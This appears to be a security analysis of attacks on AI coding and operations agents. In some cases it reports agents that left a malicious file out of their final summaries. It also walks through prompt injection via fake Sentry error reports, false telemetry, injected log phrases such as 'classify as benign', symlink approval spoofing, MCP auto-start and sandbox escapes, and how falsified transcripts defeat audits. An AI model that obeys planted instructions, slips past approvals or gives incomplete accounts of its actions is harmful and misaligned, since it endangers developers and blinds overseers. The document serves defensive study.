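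The researchers ran these tests in isolated environments with the agents' usual approval prompts turned off. They also counted an attack as successful if the agent tried to carry it out, even if something blocked the attempt. OpenSkillRisk also counts blocked attempts as unsafe. Both benchmarks therefore measure how often an agent attempts a harmful action, and actual harm may be much less frequent.

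Neither benchmark compares the agent with an attacker who has no agent to redirect. Liu and colleagues did run three models without the risky skills. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini's rate of unsafe actions rose from 2.2% without the skill to 29.5% with it on tasks paired with plainly malicious skills, and from 16.1% to 50.0% on context-dependent tasks. This is useful evidence that the skills caused much of the unsafe behaviour, but it doesn't measure marginal risk, which in this case is how much the agent adds to the attacker's capabilities.

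Suppose an attacker has another way to reach the same goal, which works with probability $b$, and can also try the agent, which works with probability $s$. If the two attempts are independent and the attacker makes both, the agent raises the chance of success by

$$(b+s-bs)-b=s(1-b).$$

If an attacker can redirect an agent half the time and has no other route, the agent adds 50 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success. It adds 5 points if the other route works 90% of the time, and nothing if the other route always works. The redirection success rate is the same in all three cases, so it cannot measure marginal risk by itself. People who publish malicious skills may well have another route, since an ordinary software package can run code as soon as a developer installs it, without redirecting an agent.

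### Skilled labour

Malware usually does only what its author prepared it to do. An agent can read an unfamiliar project, work out where the valuable data is, and try something else when a command fails. An intruder who lacks the skills to do this might want to use the victim's agent instead.

That intruder can often use their own agent instead. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX and similar agent systems designed for penetration testing, which normally means trying to break into a system, with permission, to test its defences. Mandiant (2026), Google's security consulting business, reports that attackers are handing operational tasks to AI. If the intruder's agent can send commands to the compromised machine, redirecting the victim's agent adds little or no skill. It may save the cost of running a model, but that is unlikely to matter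 to an intruder who is after something valuable.

The victim's agent could be more useful to an attacker who can't run commands where the work needs doing. In one of the CARI experiments, a malicious service directed an agent to collect details of its own machine, then collect details of the internal network, and finally send out a credential. Three models completed all three stages in all 15 of their trials. This is a real gain for an attacker with no code on that machine, but the researchers had written the plan beforehand, so the agents contributed more labour than expertise.

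The victim's agent may also know things that the intruder's agent doesn't, such as which server holds customer records. But if malware can read the victim's agent's memory and project files, it can pass that information to the intruder's agent.

### People's trust

Customers may give a company's chatbot information that they would never give a stranger. *Rogue Agent*, published by the security company Varonis in July 2026, describes another flaw in Dialogflow CX that could have let an attacker exploit this trust. Developers could add their own Python code to a chatbot's conversations, so anyone with permission to edit those conversations could also run code. Google ran the code for all such chatbots in a company's project in one shared environment, where code from one chatbot could take over the others. An attacker could then read customers' conversations and make the chatbots ask for passwords.

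The Hacker News (2026) points out that the attacker would most likely be an insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account, and that the attack did not involve tricking the model. Permission to edit the one chatbot already allowed the attacker to run code for it. The flaw added the ability to reach the other chatbots and ask their users for passwords in the company's name. An administrator could also grant the editing permission for the whole project. Someone with that wider permission could already edit every chatbot openly, so the flaw would have added little except concealment.

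Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and finished the work in June. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), a Google Cloud spokesperson said the company had fully mitigated the problem, knew of no sign that it had affected customers, and did not require them to do anything. Varonis also knows of no real attacks, but it advises customers to check past changes to their chatbots and says Google recommends this too. The flaw never received a CVE number, the identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so anyone estimating risk from that catalogue would miss it.

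Developers may trust coding agents in a similar way, by accepting a change because the task looks finished. In *MMSkillRisk*, agents completed the user's task and also attempted the attacker's action in 36.5% of cases, so a finished task is weak evidence that nothing else happened. The agent's final message may not help much either. In the memory-file study, Claude Code mentioned the malicious file in about two thirds of its final messages, but OpenCode rarely did with either model. In 18 sessions, OpenCode described the file as an attack in its recorded reasoning, but it mentioned the file in only four of the final messages.

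An attacker who redirects an agent gains something if a developer approves harmful code from the agent but would have rejected it from a stranger. False records can extend this misplaced trust to managers and investigators. But if the attacker's malware can already publish code under the developer's account without review, the developer's trust in the agent adds nothing.

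## What do falsified records add to the harm?

Records help a company notice an attack, work out who was responsible and repair the damage. They also let people make decisions about work they did not watch. For example, a manager might approve a code change because the agent reported that every test passed. An attacker who can falsify records may therefore do more harm with the same access. Whether the agent is responsible for that extra harm depends mostly on who writes each record and where they keep it.

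### Four kinds of record

An agent's work usually leaves four kinds of record, and code running in the agent's environment has a different amount of influence over each.

| Record | Who writes it | Who relies on it | Could code in the agent's environment change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System logs | The operating system, applications and network services | Security staff, investigators and some AI agents | Yes, if the log is on the same machine and the code has sufficient rights. Usually not after a copy reaches another machine |
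| Agent transcript | The harness | Developers, auditors and often the agent itself | Often, because the harness and its files tend to belong to the same account |
| Approvals | The harness or a separate authorization server | Tools that carry out the action, managers and auditors | Often, if the harness writes them. Not if a separate server does |
| The agent's summary | The model | Users, managers and other agents | Indirectly, by changing what the model reads |

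The transcript gives the fullest account of what an agent did, but usually nobody outside the harness confirms it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log that the same software wrote.

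Transcripts can mislead even without an attacker. One of the harnesses, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found gaps like this in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Everything in those transcripts was true, but a reader could not tell that anything was missing.

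Approvals have a similar weakness. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm that says a person approves every external email. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, and the mail server shows that the email went out, but the authorization server, which issues permissions, has no entry permitting that email. The confirmation shows only that the chat window logged an event under somebody's account. Zhao quotes a draft internet standard under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Malware running as the user might be able to forge the confirmation, but it would also have to break into the authorization server to forge an entry there.

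An attacker can make an agent's summary false without editing it. The attacker can also benefit when the agent leaves something out, as OpenCode did in the memory-file study.

### Delay and wrong decisions

False records raise risk partly by delaying discovery. An intruder who goes unnoticed for longer can take more, which raises $L(h)$, and can make more attempts, which raises $P(h)$. Investigators who can't trust the records may also have to replace every key the intruder could have reached.

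An attacker can sometimes cause this delay without altering a log. Security teams now use language models to sort alerts and summarize incidents, and many log fields contain text that the attacker chose, such as the username in a failed login. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested whether instructions in such fields could mislead the model. The instructions succeeded 26.6% of the time on average with a simple prompt and 11.8% with the strongest defence. Summaries were the most vulnerable. One type of attack, which supplied misleading context, succeeded in up to 96% of cases without defences and 38% when the researchers restricted the form of the model's output. These attacks make the summary false but leave the log accurate, since it records text the attacker did send.

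Newer models seem better at ignoring crude attempts to mislead them through log entries. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added phrases such as "classify as benign" to log fields that an attacker could write to. Gemini 4 never closed an alert because of these phrases and rated some of the altered cases as more serious. A smaller model closed one alert because of the added text but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed, so the attack hurt the attacker more than it helped. The researchers call fixed phrases like these a weak test.

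False records also lead people and agents to take harmful actions they would not otherwise have taken. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have worked before. An attacker falsely reports that a secure library keeps failing and that a malicious one works well, so the agent recommends the malicious library to other users. The false reports are the means of attack in this case, whereas an intruder who falsifies a log to avoid discovery has usually done some harm already.

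### Records on other machines

Intruders were altering logs on machines they controlled long before anyone used AI agents. By 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey had designed a log for machines that an intruder might take over. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), their method prevented undetected changes to entries written before the break-in. It could not guarantee later entries, because the intruder might control the program writing them. If malware already has enough rights to erase a laptop's logs, having the laptop's agent erase them adds nothing to $G$, the set of capabilities the attacker gains.

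The harm an agent adds by falsifying records therefore depends on whether it lets the attacker influence records kept off the laptop. Sending logs to another machine protects old entries, but malware that controls the laptop can often send false new ones without the agent's help. The agent adds more harm if it can write to records that the malware cannot, such as those in a change-approval system that accepts requests only through the agent's protected connection.

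The attacker may instead start with no code on the laptop but with a way to write to a record that the laptop's agent will read.

### Agentjacking

Tenet Security demonstrated an attack of this type, which it called Agentjacking, in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026). Sentry is a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. A website's code contains a public key that lets visitors' browsers report crashes, so anyone who finds the key can submit a report too. Tenet submitted reports of errors that never happened, with instructions presented as advice on fixing them. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with outstanding errors, the agent fetched the false report and ran the command it contained.

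A false record thus led to goal redirection and then to code execution under the developer's account. The attacker began with only the ability to submit an error report, so the gain is large and would include any keys and private code the account could access. An attacker already running malware under that account would gain almost nothing from the same false report.

Tenet found 2,388 organizations with valid keys that an outsider could use to submit reports, according to Muncaster (2026) in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. That count doesn't show how many of them had connected an agent to Sentry. Tenet also says that more than 100 agents acted on its reports, and Muncaster gives a success rate of 85% across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Multiplying 85% by 2,388 would overstate the number of likely victims, because an attack also needs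 a developer who asks an agent to look at the errors and lets it run commands. Tenet sells security for AI agents, and SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* notes that the company has released a tool to reduce this risk.

According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It did add a filter for one specific piece of text. Neither The Next Web nor Muncaster reports a response from the companies that make the agents.

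Sentry's position is understandable, since a service that takes crash reports from strangers' browsers can't reliably tell which reported crashes really happened. The filter blocks only one wording of the attack, and telling the agents to ignore untrusted data didn't stop them from running the code either. The remaining defense is to limit what an agent may do after reading such a report, which is mostly up to the agent's maker and the company using it.

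### False explanations in telemetry

Agents that run a company's servers face a similar attack. They rely on telemetry, which covers logs, performance measurements and traces of requests passing through a system. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) studied an outsider who could use only a system's public interface. The outsider sent requests that caused errors, and the telemetry recorded some of the text in those requests. That text gave a plausible but false explanation of the errors and suggested a harmful repair, such as reverting to a software version with a known flaw.

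The researchers tried this on three simulated online services, with two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The agent proposed the attacker's repair in about 90% of the 180 trials.

Both models are now old. The success rate was 96% against the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 84% against GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Pasquini and colleagues expected more capable models to resist better, because the planted text often looked out of place in a log. Current models may well resist better, so the 90% figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for them.

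The findings of a second experiment are likely to stay relevant for longer. The researchers replaced the false explanations with ten standard prompt injections, which openly told the agent to do something else. None worked, even in the setting that had been easiest for the attacker, and the agent recognized the telemetry as malicious in more than half of the trials. Since false accounts of what went wrong had succeeded where these direct orders failed, Gemini 4's resistance to phrases such as "classify as benign" is weak evidence of how it would handle a believable false explanation.

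Human review might not catch the false diagnosis, because the agents often made it more convincing by adding true details, such as the exact version of the server software. Pasquini and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the agent recommended the harmful repair, and they did not test how often a human operator would have agreed to it.

In tests, a filter stopped every attack by replacing text that outsiders could have written with neutral labels before the agents read any telemetry. The agents could still do their jobs because they seldom needed that text. The filter wouldn't stop an attacker who could alter the agent's tools or its other sources of information, so it offers little protection against someone who already runs code inside the system.

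### Missing entries in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can find and summarize a company's documents. The company's audit log is supposed to record each document Copilot opens for a user. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how a researcher at the security training company Pistachio noticed in July 2025 that some entries were missing. A user could cause this deliberately, but it also happened by accident. Another researcher had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

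The flaw mattered because it let users read documents without leaving the usual record. An employee about to join a competitor could have hidden which company files they read. Comparing access rights with and without the flaw would show no gain, since users couldn't open any more documents, but Microsoft still accepted the report as a vulnerability and rated it "important", the level below "critical". This fits FIRST's view that letting someone deny what they did harms integrity.

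Microsoft completed its fix in August 2025 but gave the flaw no CVE number and told Pistachio it had no plans to notify customers. It first explained that it issues CVE numbers when customers need to act, and that this fix would reach them automatically. It later said the flaw was not severe enough for a number.

That reasoning works better for most flaws than for missing records. An automatic fix makes future entries reliable but does not restore the old ones. A company that had closed an investigation because the log showed no access to a file would have had good reason to reopen it, but would have learned this only from a notice. Companies legally required to track access to personal data had a reason to know about the missing records even if nobody had attacked them.

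A similar gap appeared soon afterwards in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, reports that the audit log did not record when someone changed who could use an agent or whether its conversations were logged. Microsoft rated this "important" too and fixed it by October 2025. In November, two of the four types of entry were missing again, and they were still unreliable in March 2026. Security teams reviewing the affected period could see who had used Copilot Studio, but not whether those people had changed these settings.

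Entries can also go missing because a customer has misconfigured its logging. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that one wrong setting can make Copilot's audit entries disappear from a company's monitoring, with no sign of the gap in the remaining data.

### Protecting entries after they are written

Engineers have several ways to make a log harder to alter. Append-only storage accepts new entries but refuses changes to old ones. Cryptographic chaining makes changes visible by giving each entry a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on the entry's text and on the hash before it:

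$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash, $\|$ joins the two, and $H$ is the function that produces the new hash. If someone changes the third entry, the third hash and every later one no longer match.

An attacker who controls the whole log can defeat a hash chain by deleting the log or calculating a new chain from the start. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes a defence for robots controlled by language models in which the system regularly signs the latest hash or stores it with a separate service. The time between these signed or stored hashes determines how much recent history an attacker could remove without immediate detection. The hashes should also be kept outside the control of whoever runs the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders must still trust an organization that keeps its own append-only log.

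Even a perfect hash chain protects an entry only after it is written, so it cannot ensure that the entry is true. Dai and colleagues made a harness write false transcripts as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. Hash-chaining Sentry's error reports would likewise have preserved Tenet's false ones.

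A chain also can't reveal that an event was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for chained agent logs, explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the log. Zhao explains why this matters for anyone checking a company's claims. Suppose an agent sends three approved emails in one case, and in another also sends a fourth without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody can use it alone to confirm that a person approved every email. However, one reliable record of an unapproved email is enough to disprove that claim.

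### Separate log writers

A second log, written by something the harness doesn't control, can expose both false and missing entries. Dai and colleagues built one that recorded everything passing between the harness and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed, then compared it with the harness's transcript. Anything that appeared only in the second log had been omitted from the transcript, and anything that appeared only in the transcript had been invented or altered.

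Automatic comparison worked much better than careful reading. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the transcript copies altered in one place and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the automatic comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered transcripts, but it found that SWE-agent had dropped real tool calls from 15 of them.

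The method depends on the attacker being unable to alter the second log. The researchers assumed that the harness could not write to it and that the person running the system was honest. Malware with administrator rights on the machine that stores the log could defeat the comparison. A model provider's own copy of the traffic would help in that case, and in this study the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the second log exactly. The tests covered only five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so longer jobs may be harder to check.

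A second log would have accurately recorded that the agent received an error report and ran a command. That record would help an investigator afterwards, but it would not have prevented Agentjacking, because it would not have given the agent any sign that the error was invented. Preventing the harm requires a check before the agent acts. In Zhao's example, the mail server could refuse to send an email unless the authorization server had issued a permission for that recipient and attachment.

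Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, starting in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products. Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company might therefore meet the requirement with a log that only the harness writes.

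## Why do vendors disagree about the same flaw in a coding agent?

An approval prompt should let a user stop an agent before it does harm. In July 2026, the security company Wiz reported in *GhostApproval* that a malicious project could make six coding agents write to files outside the project's folder. Some of the agents asked for approval first, but showed only the name of a harmless file. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cursor and Google fixed the flaw, and the makers of Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report. Anthropic replied that the attack fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks it expects Claude Code to withstand.

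Vendors disagree largely because they assume different baselines for what the user has already authorized. Some assume that a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit has already granted the access, so a misleading prompt gives the attacker nothing more. Others assume the user agreed only to what the prompt displayed, in which case the attacker gains a lot.

### Six products and several flaws

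GhostApproval relies on a symbolic link, an entry in a folder that looks like an ordinary file but points to a file somewhere else. Writing to the link changes that other file. Attackers have abused such links for decades. In Wiz's tests, a malicious project contained the link and written instructions for the agent. When a developer asked the agent to set up the project, the agent could change a file that controls who may log in to the developer's machine. This could give an attacker who controlled only the project's contents lasting remote access to the machine.

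The six products failed in different ways.

| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the agent had written to the file | Fixed, CVE-2026-12958 |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the agent had written to the file | Acknowledged, no fix yet |
| Augment | No request for approval | Acknowledged, no fix yet |
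| Cursor | The link's harmless name, before the agent wrote anything | Fixed, CVE-2026-50549 |
| Google Antigravity | The link's harmless name, before the agent wrote anything | Fixed, CVE under consideration |
| Claude Code | The link's harmless name, before the agent wrote anything | Rejected |

Users of the first three products had no chance to refuse, so nobody can defend those products by saying the user approved the edit. The disagreement is about the other three, where the user did approve something. Cursor and Google treated the misleading prompt as a vulnerability, but Anthropic did not. Wiz writes that most vendors fixed the problem, but by its own count only three of the six had.

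Claude Code's behaviour was odd because the model had detected the link. Its recorded reasoning identified the real file, but the approval prompt, which the harness produces, showed the user only the name "project_settings.json". A log of approvals would presumably contain the same harmless name, so even if the attacker never altered the log, an investigator reading it would wrongly conclude that the developer had agreed to a routine edit.

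Anthropic rejected the report on 15 February 2026, a day after Wiz submitted it. In July it told Wiz that an internal review had led it to add a warning about symbolic links to Claude Code in version 2.1.32, released on 5 February. That seems to conflict with Wiz's table, which lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. The warning may have missed the case Wiz tested, or one of the version numbers may be wrong. Wiz agrees that versions from 2.1.173 onwards warn users before writing to sensitive files through a link.

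The warning suggests that an accurate prompt was practical, which weakens any defence that providing one would have been too burdensome. It doesn't establish whether the flaw was a vulnerability. Microsoft planned to fix the Windows bug that let administrators force a restart even though the bug crossed no security boundary, and Anthropic may likewise have improved a prompt without accepting that it had promised anything.

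### CVE-2026-39861 is a different flaw

CVE-2026-39861 is a separate flaw from GhostApproval, though both involve Claude Code and symbolic links. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* describes a flaw in the sandbox. A program inside the sandbox could create a link to somewhere outside the project, and Claude Code's main process, which runs outside the sandbox, would then write through that link without asking the user. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) also credits a different researcher. Anthropic fixed this flaw in version 2.1.64, but that doesn't mean it accepted GhostApproval.

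In GhostApproval, the link came with the project and the user saw a misleading prompt. In CVE-2026-39861, a sandboxed program made the link and the user saw no prompt. Neither that program nor Claude Code could write outside the project on its own, but together they could, so the attacker clearly gained a new capability.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes another escape from Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic accepted this attack, even though it required the user to download a malicious project and run Claude Code on it. The attacker's starting position was much the same as in GhostApproval. Anthropic likely treated the two differently because this attack broke out of a sandbox without the user's approval.

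### What did the user agree to?

Anthropic argues that the attacker did not get past any control that Claude Code enforces. The user confirmed that they trusted the folder before the session started, and later approved the edit to a file they were entitled to change. Chen's installer case is similar because Windows did what the administrator had set it up to do.

This argument is stronger than it may look because developers often build and run the projects they trust, which already lets the project's code do anything their account can do. A malicious project could change the login file without an agent, and a more accurate approval prompt would not prevent it. Anthropic's baseline is therefore a user who has already given the project broad access.

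Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information. A user who trusts a folder has agreed to let the agent work there, and a user who approves a change to a settings file has agreed to change that file, but neither has agreed to let a stranger log in. Wiz's baseline is the same user with the same agent and a truthful prompt.

A company deciding whether to use coding agents at all might choose another baseline, a developer who downloads the project and only reads it. Reading a project doesn't normally run its code, so nearly all of the risk in GhostApproval would come from the agent.

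The effect of the misleading prompt depends on how many users it persuades. Let $q$ be the probability that a developer asks an agent to work on such a project and the agent attempts the harmful edit. Let $a_m$ be the probability that the developer approves after seeing the misleading name, and $a_t$ the probability that they approve after seeing the true destination. The misleading prompt raises the probability of harm by

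$$\Delta P = q\,(a_m - a_t).$$

Suppose 90% of developers would approve an edit if the prompt displayed an ordinary settings file, but only 40% would if it displayed the login file. The misleading name adds 50 percentage points to the approval rate among developers who reach the prompt. If 90% would approve either way, the name adds nothing. If the agent writes to the file before asking, the effective approval rate is 100%, whatever the prompt displays.

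Neither Wiz nor Anthropic reports a measurement of $a_t$. The closest evidence is in Anthropic's May 2026 article *How we contain Claude across products*. Anthropic found in its usage data that users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the prompts became more frequent. Many users might therefore have approved the edit even if the prompt had shown the real file name. But most requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how people respond to an unusual one.

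The same finding counts against Anthropic's reply to Wiz. If users often approve without paying attention, an approval is weak evidence that they chose to grant the access. Anthropic seems to recognize this problem in its product design. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company favours fixed limits on an agent's access to files, the network and programs over relying only on permission prompts or the model's own caution.

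Anthropic's documentation supported both sides of the argument. In an October 2025 version of *How we approach security*, Anthropic wrote that write operations were "strictly confined to the project scope, creating a clear security boundary". If that statement was still in place when Wiz sent its report four months later, GhostApproval violated the stated boundary. But the same page made users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. By November 2026, Anthropic had changed the description. It now explains that the boundary is a permission prompt for the agent's file tools in manual mode, and that an approved command can still write anywhere the user's account can. Users have to turn on the sandbox for the operating system to restrict commands.

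The new wording is more accurate but commits the vendor to less, so a triage team could now reject a report of an attack that the older documentation appeared to rule out.

### TrustFall and the meaning of a trusted folder

A dispute over what trusting a folder means had arisen two months earlier. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, compared four command-line coding agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. All four could start an MCP server specified in a project's settings as soon as the user agreed to trust the folder, which was the default answer. The server then ran with the user's full rights. The harness started the server without any decision by the model, so even a model that resisted prompt injection perfectly would not have prevented it from starting.

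The four products gave users different amounts of information. Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI both warned about the servers, but only Gemini CLI listed them by name. Claude Code and Copilot CLI only asked whether the user trusted the folder.

Anthropic declined this report too. As Adversa AI describes Anthropic's position, the trust dialog is the security boundary for all of a project's settings, and accepting it means consenting to everything those settings do. Whether the same code with the same rights counts as a vulnerability can therefore depend on whether it runs before the user answers the dialog or after they accept it. In line with this rule, Anthropic patched a flaw that let MCP servers start too early, and Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes other ways, since patched, for a project to run code before the user had answered.

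Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw its boundary there, but complains that users don't know what they are accepting. Claude Code's dialog described permission to "read, edit, and execute files here", but an MCP server could read files anywhere the user could. Before version 2.1, the dialog had warned that a project's settings could run code, and had let users trust the folder with MCP servers turned off. The earlier dialog is a clear baseline for Adversa AI's complaint because it gave users more information.

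Adversa AI also points to an inconsistency. If a project's settings would turn off Claude Code's permission prompts, the user sees a separate red warning with refusal as the default. No such warning appears when a project starts its own MCP servers, which Adversa AI considers more dangerous. Anthropic answered that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that the red warning is an extra precaution which doesn't imply that a boundary is missing elsewhere.

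Consent is hardest to establish when companies run Claude Code in automated systems that check proposed changes to their software, because nobody is present to give it. Adversa AI found that the trust dialog never appears there, so a stranger's proposed change could start a server without anyone accepting the folder. The company arguably consented when it set up the system, but it did so before the stranger's change existed. Adversa AI advises against running Claude Code this way on changes proposed by untrusted people.

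Other vendors have made similar choices. *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* (Maher, 2026) describes research by the monitoring company Datadog in which a trusted project's MCP settings could run code through OpenAI's Codex before the user typed anything. Anthropic's current documentation describes a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, though some sessions skip it.

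### Harmless inside the sandbox, harmful outside

A sandbox should make consent less important, because it limits what the agent can do whatever the user clicks. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security showed a weakness in this approach with seven findings on Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, published in July 2026. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran that file or followed its instructions, so the agent didn't have to break the sandbox.

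Many files in a project folder work like this. Some specify which tasks an editor runs when a project opens, and others specify where it finds Python. Developers built these conveniences assuming that a person had written the files. In one finding, Cursor's agent changed part of a project's Python setup, and a Cursor extension outside the sandbox then ran the altered file. Other findings involved a command that had side effects despite its safe-sounding name, and a background service that could do things the sandbox prevented the agent from doing.

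The sandbox makes the attacker's gain easy to identify. Its maker has promised to keep the agent inside certain limits, so the baseline is an attacker who controls the agent within those limits, and the gain is anything the attacker can do beyond them.

The vendors still judged the findings differently. Cursor fixed the ones in its product. OpenAI fixed a flaw in Codex and paid a high-severity bounty for the report. Google accepted two findings on Antigravity as valid sandbox bypasses but downgraded both because it considered them hard to exploit. For one, it said an attacker would need to trick the user or get them to trust a project containing a prompt injection. In The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Pillar responds that trusting a poisoned project is exactly the everyday risk coding agents introduce.

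Google and Anthropic draw different conclusions from the user's decision to trust a project. Google treats it as a reason to think an attack is unlikely, which lowers $q$ but leaves the attacker's gain unchanged. Anthropic treats it as permission and therefore counts no gain for the attacker. Google's approach is closer to an estimate of marginal risk, but it requires evidence of how often developers open malicious projects, which neither Google nor Pillar provides.

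Anthropic has treated two similar cases in Claude Code differently. Under its May 2026 bounty rules, Anthropic does not count it as a vulnerability if a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking and other software then runs those files. It holds the user responsible for choosing that mode. In the other case, code inside Claude Code's sandbox could create a missing settings file, and commands in that file ran outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code started. GitLab lists this as a vulnerability, and Anthropic fixed it. In both cases, a file written within the project later causes code to run with the user's permissions. The difference is that the sandbox was supposed to protect the settings file, whereas Anthropic promised no such protection in the automatic editing mode.

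Cursor's decisions are also hard to explain by a single principle. It fixed GhostApproval and the Pillar findings, but in February 2026 it closed a report from the security company Cymulate within eight days, saying that findings which require a malicious program "lack an attack vector". Cymulate objected that Cursor had ignored half of the report, in which text planted in a web page or README could lead the agent to create the malicious program itself. The two companies seem to have made different assumptions about what the attacker can do at the start. If an attacker must first place a program on the machine, the flaw may add little, but if the attacker needs only text, it adds the ability to run code.

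AWS at first closed a related report from Cymulate that Kiro, AWS's coding tool, could alter files that run commands when a project opens. After Cymulate published its research, AWS assigned the flaw a CVE number with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Kiro now asks for approval before changing such files.

### What the written rules count

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish rules for reports of flaws in their AI products. Some rules set a flaw's severity, while others determine whether a researcher can earn a reward, so they aren't equivalent. The table compares how each company treats attacks on an agent.

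| Company | Prompt injection | Unauthorized actions | Changes to an agent's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Rated by its security impact | Counts if the attacker performs privileged actions on behalf of another user | Not a separate category |
| Google | Judged by its effects | Counts if the attack changes a victim's account or data | Counts if it lastingly manipulates a victim's AI environment |
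| OpenAI | Counts if an outsider's text works at least half the time and causes a harmful action or leak | Counts if the harm is plausible and material | Not a separate category |
| Anthropic | Not a separate category | Counts if the attack bypasses Claude Code's approval prompt for commands | Not a separate category, though it has fixed such a flaw |

Microsoft comes closest to requiring an effect across a boundary. It rates a prompt injection as critical if an attacker can steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges without any user interaction. If the attack needs one or more clicks, the rating drops one level to important. Anthropic, by contrast, took a click to mean there was no vulnerability at all in its reply to Wiz. Under Microsoft's rules, the Claude Code version of GhostApproval would probably count as important.

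Under its separate criteria for Windows, Microsoft rates a flaw by the more serious effect an attacker can achieve by combining it with something Windows does by design. If a vendor applied this rule to the sandbox findings in coding agents, it would rate a forbidden file change as code execution whenever the editor later ran the file, even if the editor was working as intended.

Google's current rules took effect in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek, they cover attacks that change a victim's account or data or leak sensitive information without the user's approval, along with lasting changes to the AI environment. They exclude harmful text produced by a model. Even a flaw of a type the rules cover can be ineligible for a reward. The programmer Simon Willison noted in November 2025 that Google listed data theft and code execution through Antigravity's browser agent as known issues,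 which made them ineligible even though Google did not deny that the attacks worked.

An earlier Google rule was unusually explicit about baselines. Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of AI that were "already possible with other tools", such as finding a flaw that a public scanning program could also find. Microsoft still makes a similar comparison for harmful content, considering whether information is readily available to the public and whether a model greatly reduces the effort or expertise needed to cause harm. Neither company applies that comparison to prompt injection, where both look at what the attack achieves.

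OpenAI (2026) set up its safety bounty partly for problems that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability, so a report need not show that an attacker crossed a security boundary. It does have to show that an attack is reliable. The 50% threshold makes reports easier to check, but it could exclude serious attacks. If an attack works 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times succeeds at least once with probability

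$$1-(1-0.1)^{10}\approx 0.65.$$

That attack would fall below OpenAI's threshold, but it would succeed against most victims if the attacker could target each of them ten times. The threshold also measures how reliably the attack works rather than what it adds to the attacker's existing capabilities.

Anthropic requires a working demonstration and excludes jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety training, although it accepts reports of those elsewhere. OpenAI's safety bounty also excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic's rules also allow the company to describe a security risk in its documentation instead of fixing the flaw or rejecting the report, in which case the researcher may receive $100. A better warning is reasonable when users have misunderstood a product, but it protects only those who read it.

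A company may also accept a finding without telling the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that all three companies paid for reports of prompt injections that stole credentials from agents working on GitHub, but none published a CVE. The payments are better evidence than the CVE catalogue that the companies took these attacks seriously.

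The rules are mostly written for attacks in which an outsider uses an agent to reach a victim. They fit less well when the attacker already runs malware under the victim's account and then redirects an agent running under that account. Microsoft would have to decide whether the attacker is acting on behalf of "another user" when the operating system registers only one. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic do not list the case where the agent holds a key that the malware cannot use.

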